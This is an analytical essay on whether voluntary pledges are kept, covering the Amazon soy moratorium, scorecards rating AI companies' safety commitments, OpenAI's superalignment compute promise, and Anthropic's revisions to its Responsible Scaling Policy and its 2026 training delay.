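Growers' associations argued that private companies were overriding Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property. The traders refused soy from any newly cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. In August 2025 Cade, Brazil's antitrust regulator, suspended the moratorium, but it soon allowed it to continue until the end of the year, as Bloomberg reported in *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025).

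Mato Grosso, a leading soy state, did the most damage to the moratorium by withdrawing tax breaks from participating companies as of 1 January 2026. Machado da Costa (2026), in *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória*, values the incentives at stake at 4.7 billion reais. Within days the state's governor announced that Abiove and major traders were leaving, according to The Dairy Site's *Brazil soy traders move to exit Amazon deforestation pact* (2026). Abiove said that individual companies could stay in the moratorium and forgo the tax breaks. Mongabay (2026) reported that by July no companies remained on the moratorium's list of signatories.

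On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional but that states may deny tax incentives to companies that take part. It also ended all pending cases about the agreement, as O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026) explains. The traders are therefore free to renew their promise, though they could lose tax incentives if they do. Sá Pessoa noticed that Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. At the end of November, Garattoni's *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (2026) still described it as abandoned.

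A study published in *Science* in July projects that its end will lead to 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years. The 13 million hectares in the title of Rajão and colleagues' brief are the area they consider at risk.

### What went with follow-through

The soy traders changed their behavior, at least for a time. The Roundtable's signatories show no sign of having changed theirs, and companies with climate targets fall somewhere in between.

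| | Roundtable statement | Climate targets | Soy moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All stakeholders, in every respect | Often only part of a company's emissions | One crop, one region and one cut-off date |
| Source of evidence | None agreed | Mostly the company's own reports | Public satellite maps and supplier audits |
| Named monitor | None | Some targets have one | A working group that included campaigners |
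| Who could walk away | Customers and investors, with no agreed test | Customers and investors, who seldom noticed failures | Large buyers who had come close to a boycott |
| Result | No measurable improvement in violations | About 60% of targets for 2020 met | 35% less deforestation in areas at risk over a decade, then abandonment |

Narrow scope, public data, a named monitor and a buyer who could stop buying were all associated with companies keeping their pledges. These features plausibly work together, because a buyer can't punish a breach that nobody has found, and a monitor can't find one unless the pledge specifies what to look for. In a Columbia Business School summary of the Roundtable research, Rajgopal calls customers the best remaining check on unenforceable promises, though one limited by what customers can find out. His example is the boycotts of Nike over child labour.

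Three cases can't show which of these features mattered most, because the soy moratorium had all of them and the Roundtable statement had none. The results are also in different units, so nobody can say how much better the soy traders did than the companies with climate targets. And the features may partly result from companies' willingness to act. Traders could accept a precise rule fairly easily while farmers had plenty of old pasture to plant. If keeping the promise had required the traders to stop expanding, they might have insisted on vaguer wording.

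The climate targets for 2020 had numbers and dates, yet almost a third still disappeared with little protest, so precision achieves little unless somebody is watching. The soy moratorium was both precise and monitored, but it collapsed when a state government made it expensive for traders to stay in. European buyers, who had posed the main threat of a boycott in 2006, may also have had limited leverage by then, since China was the top destination for Brazil's soy exports, according to Sá Pessoa. Good monitoring exposed the traders' departure without giving anyone the power to stop it.

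Public data would be the hardest of the four features for AI developers to reproduce. Satellites can photograph a cleared forest without the landowner's consent. They can also photograph a data centre, but the picture won't show whether the developer is testing its models as it promised.

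## What scorecards of AI companies' promises can and cannot show

Researchers have no direct way to check whether AI companies keep their promises, so they mostly read what the companies publish. Several groups use this material to make scorecards. They split each promise into indicators, which are questions with fairly clear answers, then search public documents for evidence and award points.

### From a promise to a point

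The White House commitment on the security of unreleased model weights included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues made this clause one of their 30 indicators. A company earned the point if public evidence showed that only staff who needed the weights for their work could access them. Limits on access to data or code did not count.

OpenAI earned the point because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including the weights. The start-up Inflection scored zero because it had mentioned restricting access to data and code but not to the weights. Anthropic also scored zero because its safety framework described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. A company with such tools would probably use them to protect its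 most valuable files, and one more sentence in the framework might have earned Anthropic the point.

That sentence would also have changed the ranking. OpenAI came first, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Anthropic came second with 24 (80%). Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion. With that much initial disagreement, a lead of one indicator means little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple, which satisfied only four indicators, is far too large for scoring disagreements to explain.

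The total also depends on how finely the researchers divided each commitment. Public reporting has seven indicators and the security of model weights has three, so reporting counts for more than twice as much. All 16 companies got a point for joining a US government consortium on AI safety, which counts as much as running a programme to detect insider threats. Some points are also given by default, such as the four Anthropic received for marking AI-generated audio and images because its models produce neither.

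The companies averaged 52% in the version of the paper published in conference proceedings in October 2025, and 53% in another version. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the early signatories earned part of their high score for things they would have done anyway.

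### What a zero means

Of all the commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may still protect their weights, since a lack of documents doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. If ten of the 16 companies guarded their weights well but only five of those ten described how, 11 companies would still score zero, including five that guarded their weights well.

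Zeros on other commitments can be more informative. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems, for example by paying them through a bug bounty. Eight companies scored zero on this. A bounty only works if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to announce it. A zero here is therefore good evidence that the company had no working bounty for AI flaws. Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty programme but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems, so a researcher who found a flaw in one of them could not have been sure of being paid.

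Companies have better reasons to keep quiet about security, but these reasons don't justify complete silence. A company can say it has a programme to detect insider threats without publishing its logs. Each of the three indicators on model weights was met by at least one company, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the others could disclose more without weakening their security. However, a company earns these points by describing its own precautions, without any outside inspection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points this way.

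A zero can also mean that the promise hardly applies. The average score for securing model weights is 17% in the shorter version of the paper and 23% in the fuller one. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that, as far as the researchers knew, does not develop frontier models. The shorter version gives it a zero, while the fuller version gives it all three points by default. With 16 companies in the average, that raises it by about six percentage points, although no company's security has changed.

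Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by scoring disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals its main sources of training data. A zero on this index means that the company did not disclose enough. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. But the index does not measure whether a company kept its promises, so a company that disclosed in detail that it had broken them could still score highly.

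The average on this index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may come from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the team added indicators and made several others stricter. The team also scored some companies for the first time. These newcomers can't account for the whole fall, because several companies scored earlier also lost points: Amazon lost 2, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

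Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the team compiled the other six from public information. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend a good deal on how much effort a company puts in. A company can therefore raise its score by assigning someone to answer the questions, which makes the index a weaker measure of general openness but helps get information out. In 2024, when the team first asked companies to submit reports, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A scorecard can apparently change what companies disclose, but these disclosures are not evidence that it changes how they build AI.

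### Scoring the words of a promise

Researchers can also score a promise before asking whether the company kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if the company did not mention the matter, to 100%, and gave a commitment worded "we may consider" a lower score than one worded "we will".

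Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores look low partly because the researchers held a young industry to the standards of much older ones. They calculated that a company that adopted the best passage any company has published on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Some of the gaps matter a great deal for accountability. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside testers report independently and without suppression. A company could therefore learn from testers that its model was dangerous and keep their findings private without breaking its framework.

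A good score for a company's wording is weak evidence of good conduct. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released Grok 4 without a system card. Another company may take precautions that it has never written down. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Readers who suspect favouritism can check each of the 780 scores, because the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for every one.

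This kind of scoring is at its best when a company rewrites a promise, since both versions are public. Two companies did so during the study:

- In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it wrote only that it "may notify" them.
- Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version compares the speed with "historical rates" and gives no figure.

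Neither company clearly justified these changes. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, and it may have kept the stricter rule internally. But outsiders no longer have a specific figure, such as a doubling in research speed, to argue about.

### The weakened pledges to pause

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found a more serious retreat. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger limits. In some cases a pause now depends on what competitors do. Two companies that will each pause only if the other does can both keep their promises without ever pausing.

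Readers can check the institute's point for themselves by comparing the old policies with the new ones. Anthropic also published long explanations when it removed its pledge in February 2026. The grades in the index are a matter of judgement, and so is whether these companies were wrong to change course.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+ on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI came second with 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. xAI, DeepSeek and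 Mistral failed.

A different panel might have given other grades. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. Experts who thought it unwise for a careful company to pause alone might have seen the weaker pledges as an improvement.

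The Future of Life Institute admits that it can hardly distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It does not grade the security of model weights because companies disclose too little about it. Wang and colleagues faced the same lack of evidence and gave 11 companies a zero. Both choices are defensible, but the total scores alone don't show that Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as failure while the Institute left it out.

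The four scorecards also give very different impressions of OpenAI.

| What the scorecard measures | Companies | Highest score | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | 83% |
| Strength of the published safety framework | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | 33% |
| Safety practices, as a panel of experts judged them | 9 | Anthropic, 2.66 | 2.28 |
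| Disclosure about the company's main model | 13 | IBM, 95 out of 100 | In a middle group that averages 36 |

These results are consistent. OpenAI had published something relevant to most of the White House commitments, which set a low bar, while its framework fell well short of what a nuclear plant would need. Quoting the 83% as the share of its promises that OpenAI keeps would be misleading.

The scorecards are not four independent opinions. The institute used SaferAI's criteria for safety frameworks and drew on its evidence, although its own panel did the grading. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index.

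### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the effort over four years. AI researchers compete hard for computing power, so this was a substantial promise, and it specified an amount, a purpose and a period.

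Outsiders could not check any of it because they did not know how much computing power OpenAI had secured or how much the effort was using. The wording also left the timing open. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, it had to give the effort 20 units by July 2027. It could provide five a year, or nothing for three years and all 20 in the fourth. So even an insider who knew that the team had received one unit in its first ten months could not have proved that OpenAI had broken its promise.

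In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later *Fortune* reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The magazine cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

Altman replied to Leike on X that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it. That summer he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, and presented this as the commitment OpenAI had made the previous July.

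The promise in Altman's post differed somewhat from OpenAI's original one. The original covered research on aligning superintelligence, whereas safety efforts across the whole company could include filtering spam or blocking abusive images. The post may also have changed the base, from the computing power OpenAI had when it made the original promise to what it had now. If that had grown from 100 units to 1,000, the original promise would still have been worth 20 units in total, while a fifth of current resources would be 200. But OpenAI could spend almost all of those 200 units on work unrelated to superintelligence. Altman's post did not say how much computing power either kind of work had received.

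The staff accounts are the best evidence available, and Leike gave part of them under his own name. But people on one team may not know what the rest of the company is doing, and people who lost an argument over resources may remember it unfairly. OpenAI's records of who used its chips could settle most of the question, though someone would still have to decide which projects counted as alignment research.

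A scorecard built from public documents could not have shown how much computing power OpenAI's alignment researchers received. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research and cited its safety framework as evidence. OpenAI would have earned that point whether those researchers had received 20% of its computing power or 1%.

### Whether scorecards punish companies that promise most

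OpenAI would have avoided this embarrassment if it had never named a figure. Critics object that scoring promises therefore discourages companies from making specific ones. Suppose one company promises ten safety practices and carries out eight, while another promises two and carries out both. The first scores 80% and the second 100%, even though the first carried out four times as many practices.

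None of the four scorecards uses this calculation, but some have a related flaw. The White House study covers only companies that signed, so DeepSeek and xAI, which did not, could not score badly. Stelling and colleagues assessed only companies that had published a framework. Cohere kept its promise to publish one and came last, while Mistral, which had made the same promise in Seoul, published none and so was not ranked.

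The AI Safety Index grades companies with and without frameworks, and those without them do not get better grades. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause hold the top four places, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which had no frameworks, both failed. Press coverage can still be harder on companies that promised more, because a company that made no pledge cannot be criticised for retreating from one. Axios, for example, put the retreat from safety pledges in its headline.

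One proposed solution is to score what companies do, whether or not they promised to do it. If the scorecard listed the same ten practices for everyone, the first company in the example would get eight out of ten and the second two, so neither would gain by promising less. The Future of Life Institute already does this in some areas. It grades the risk tests companies have run on their main models instead of the tests they say they will run. It found, for example, that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its main model helps people cause harm. It also uses the results of standard safety tests, some of which outsiders can run on a released model without the company's help.

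Because somebody has to choose the ten practices, a company that fails them can dispute the standard, which is harder to do when it has broken its own promise. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their weights, since its customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. The objection has some merit for an indicator of whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards, which is very hard to do once they have the weights. It is much weaker for the indicators on safety frameworks, because a company can publish a framework and also release its weights, as Meta had done.

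Scoring companies on their conduct instead of their promises would still miss conduct they keep hidden. Researchers can test a released model, but they can't check who has access to unreleased weights or how a company divides its computing power. Without scores for promises, the public would also lose a record of which companies keep their word, which it needs to decide how far to rely on future promises.

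A scorecard could report conduct and kept promises separately, and mark an indicator "unknown" when a lack of documents proves little. The 11 zeros for the security of weights would then become 11 unknowns, which describes the evidence more fairly. However, an "unknown" would put less pressure on a company to publish something than a zero does. To keep up the pressure, the scorers could also publish how many unknowns each company has and what it could safely disclose to resolve them.

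## The costs of precise promises: Anthropic's scaling policy

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework. It pledged to pause work on new models whenever it lacked the safeguards they needed. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and people on both sides of the decision have explained their views at length.

The pledge was an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place, or stop work until it does. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus unless it has filters that block such requests. The developer can promise this without knowing when such a model will arrive, which eases Hart's problem of writing terms for a future nobody can foresee. Outsiders know in advance which event to watch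 for and what should follow it. But somebody still has to judge whether the model has reached the stated capability and whether the filters are good enough.

### The 2023 pledge and its escape clause

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, with "scaling" referring to training ever larger models. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained when announcing the policy's third version that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

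In the first version, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the matching safety level, but it included an escape clause. Williams and Freund compare two wordings of this clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research institute. In the 2023 wording, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it.

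Anthropic widened the clause in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The 2023 wording suggests something like a rogue state, but the 2024 wording could apply to an ordinary competitor with a strong model and weak filters. This was fairly likely to happen, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

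The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records other changes that gave the company more room:

- In October 2024 it removed some exact figures from its testing method, such as a sixfold safety buffer, and doubled one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often instead of testing well.
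- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.
- In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Anthropic published a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are persuasive. People outside the company could follow the revisions but not prevent them.

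### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked the safeguards to keep risk acceptably low. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

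Anthropic then divided its safeguards into plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include security that could protect model weights from most states, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic had presented some of these measures as its own commitments in the old policy, but it now wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

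Some of Anthropic's commitments still apply regardless of what its rivals do. It promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters at least as robust as the first ones it used. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It did weaken its commitment to stronger ones in future.

Other commitments now depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone is close to building a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has met that standard, it will match their safety and delay until it can. If a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match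 it but will not necessarily delay.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did less, but now starts from weaker ones, which it raises if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because Anthropic then keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the strong ones. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

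Anthropic also added two kinds of document, including a Risk Report that it will publish every three to six months. In each report, it will assess the overall danger and explain why it is going ahead. The reports cover all its public models and the internal models it thinks pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report. Most staff can read an unredacted copy and compare it with the public one.

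The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists what Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's weapons filters as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties it ran between April and September. Outsiders can see the original wording, deadline and claimed result, which is more than most developers offer, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

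| Part of the policy | Change in version 3.0 | Effect for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A general pledge became two narrow ones that depend on rivals | Harder to check |
| Protecting weights from states | A company standard became an industry recommendation | No promise left to check |
| ASL-3 protections | Kept, whatever rivals do | Little change, since much of the evidence is internal |
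| Speeding up AI research | The first threshold moved from automating a junior researcher's job to fitting two years of progress into one | Harder to check, and reached later |
| Overall risk | Regular Risk Reports | Easier to check, apart from redactions |
| Future safety work | Specific goals in a Roadmap | Easier to see a failure, but a failure breaks no promise |

Anthropic also promised an outside review of a Risk Report, but only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The company decides whether both conditions apply. It has sought reviews earlier than this rule requires, including several by METR.

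### Karnofsky's case against the old policy

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) speaks for himself, not the company, and argues that the old policy worked when its demands were ambitious but achievable, and did harm when they were not.

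Karnofsky's main success story is resistance to jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. To meet ASL-3, researchers developed better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. Other teams had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap and fast, handle complaints about harmless questions they blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. Partner companies that sold access to the models had to run the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks the work would have stalled if Anthropic had not publicly named it as a goal. He is not sure it was the best use of so much effort.

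Outsiders can't check what Anthropic would have done without the policy, and the filters' value is also in dispute. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that people could still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly slow a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. Habryka said he had not studied the question for long.

The record on security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its network, so that a thief would struggle to copy the huge files that hold a model's weights. But Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks, which is an example of the multitask problem. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought that even a skilled employee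 with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others assumed a much weaker standard. Given this disagreement, outsiders were unlikely to agree on whether the company had met the standard.

Karnofsky's most serious objection concerns ASL-4 and above, which people generally understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the thresholds for these levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing the company almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic. He describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable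 calls.

This pressure matters because it can make a finding of "not crossed" much less reassuring, even when the written threshold stays the same. Suppose a company counts missing a real danger as a loss of 100, and its tests leave it unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing means installing filters, which the company counts as a loss of 5, it should declare a crossing whenever the chance exceeds 5%. If crossing means a pause, which it counts as a loss of 80, it will wait until the chance exceeds 80%.

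By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its newest models posed little biological risk, so it activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects similar uncertainty at later thresholds. He thinks a company that paused under such uncertainty would be unable to convince others of the danger, so it would look alarmist and its rivals would overtake it.

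He also warns that when people think a rule is unreasonable, they work hard to satisfy its letter and lose sight of its purpose. He prefers the Roadmap's goals, which he compares to a personal best, because a runner goes faster by chasing one than by chasing a world record. He expects a missed goal to embarrass the company and annoy managers, and he thinks that prospect provides most of the motivation that the old policy did. He concedes that nothing in the new text forces Anthropic to write a good Roadmap or an honest Risk Report. For that, he relies on staff who care and on outsiders who compare companies' documents.

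### Whether people could rely on the pledge

Critics reply that a policy matters to people outside the company too. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people took the pledge seriously when deciding how far to trust and support Anthropic, and that the company knew this. The policy had always been open to revision, but Anthropic described it as a "public commitment" not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, answered that they were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

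Some of Anthropic's staff accept much of this. Karnofsky holds the company responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that he and his colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which showed "pretty poor judgement". He also agreed that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety, as the promise of openness had at OpenAI. Hubinger maintains that he said only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

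Few of these critics want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold Anthropic accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the rule, instead of quietly ignoring the rule later. But he thinks the main thing enforcing the pledge was the anger that breaking it would cause. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz objects that this removes that penalty, and concludes that Anthropic now has intentions but no commitments.

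Karnofsky answers that the policy was never easy to change. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and the process took a year. He also argues that waiting until the last possible moment to revise the policy would have sent other companies a worse signal, and that this moment might have come soon.

Both sides have a point, because a public promise can make a company accept a burden as long as breaking the promise would harm it more. Building the filters was less of a burden for Anthropic than the embarrassment of abandoning them would have been, so it built them. A pause of several years would have harmed the company far more than a few weeks of bad press, so it changed the promise. The pledge therefore influenced Anthropic's everyday work but was unlikely to hold in the situation it was written for, when keeping it would be a heavy burden. Outsiders who counted on a pause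 were relying on the part of the policy that Anthropic had most reason to revise.

Williams and Freund first criticised version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They think that openly dropping the pledge and adding new documents was better than the two alternatives. In their view, Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had honoured the pledge, and keeping the pledge but using the escape clause would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they had always doubted that it would pause. They also fear that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the Risk Reports.

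A Risk Report that admits to high risk while defending a release will cause less alarm than a pause would have. Chris Painter of METR similarly warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Williams and Freund suggest firmer promises that Anthropic could have made with fairly little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing or funding for each Roadmap goal, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability level. An auditor could check these against payrolls and board minutes without having to decide how dangerous a model is. Anthropic would have much less reason to abandon such promises under pressure, though they would not replace a pause.

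### How rivals may lower their safeguards

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also said that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it could lower its requirements if another developer built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. In the February 2025 version of its own framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards were recommendations for the whole industry, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

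| Policy | When the company may do less | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It has rigorously confirmed that another developer lacks comparable safeguards | Announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and stay more protective than that developer |
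| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar measures | Nothing specific to this situation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No trigger needed, since the stronger safeguards are only recommendations | Keep ASL-3 protections and explain in a Risk Report how competitors affected its decision |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to hold the company to, because anyone can look for the announcement. The rest of the clause is much harder to check. To confirm that OpenAI is more protective than a rival, an outsider would need to know what goes on inside both companies. Requiring OpenAI to be more protective than a rival is also a weak limit if the rival is careless. If a competitor's protection stopped at 2 on a scale of 0 to 10, OpenAI could respond by cutting its own from 8 to 3 and still be more protective.

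Outsiders would find it even harder to hold Google DeepMind to its wording. The framework doesn't specify which companies count, how similar their measures must be, or whether Google DeepMind would tell anyone if it did less than the framework recommends. If the company skipped a safeguard, critics could not show that it had broken its framework.

### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic slowed development with no such pledge in force. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps the company was taking on its own. Amodei still rejected stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argued for a slower pace. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January,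 mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. He was prepared to extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

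Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. This is one other step that outsiders can easily check, because customers would notice if Anthropic put such a model on sale.

The six-week delay is a precise claim that outsiders cannot check, because they cannot see when a training run starts, and busy chips in a data centre could be doing something else. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would surely blow the whistle on a fake delay. That is plausible, since many employees must know the schedule, but an outsider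 would have to take their silence as proof.

Even the start date would not settle the question, because a delay is measured against the company's original plan. Suppose Anthropic planned to start on 20 November but started on 1 January. If new chips arrived late, it would have had to wait until January whatever it thought about safety. An auditor would need the original plan and the reasons for changing it, as well as the training records.

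The 14-day wait depends less on the company's plans, but its boundaries are unclear. Anthropic decides when it has finished training a model, whether the model advances the frontier, and which research counts as improving capabilities. An engineer might use the model on day five to fix a bug in software that both safety and capability teams use. Usage logs would show most of what happened. Earlier that month, annawang (2026) proposed a stricter rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and the wait would run from the filing date. During the wait, the developer could use the model only for safety testing, which would leave much less room for dispute.

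In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). With that access, the team could ask for the training schedule and the usage logs.

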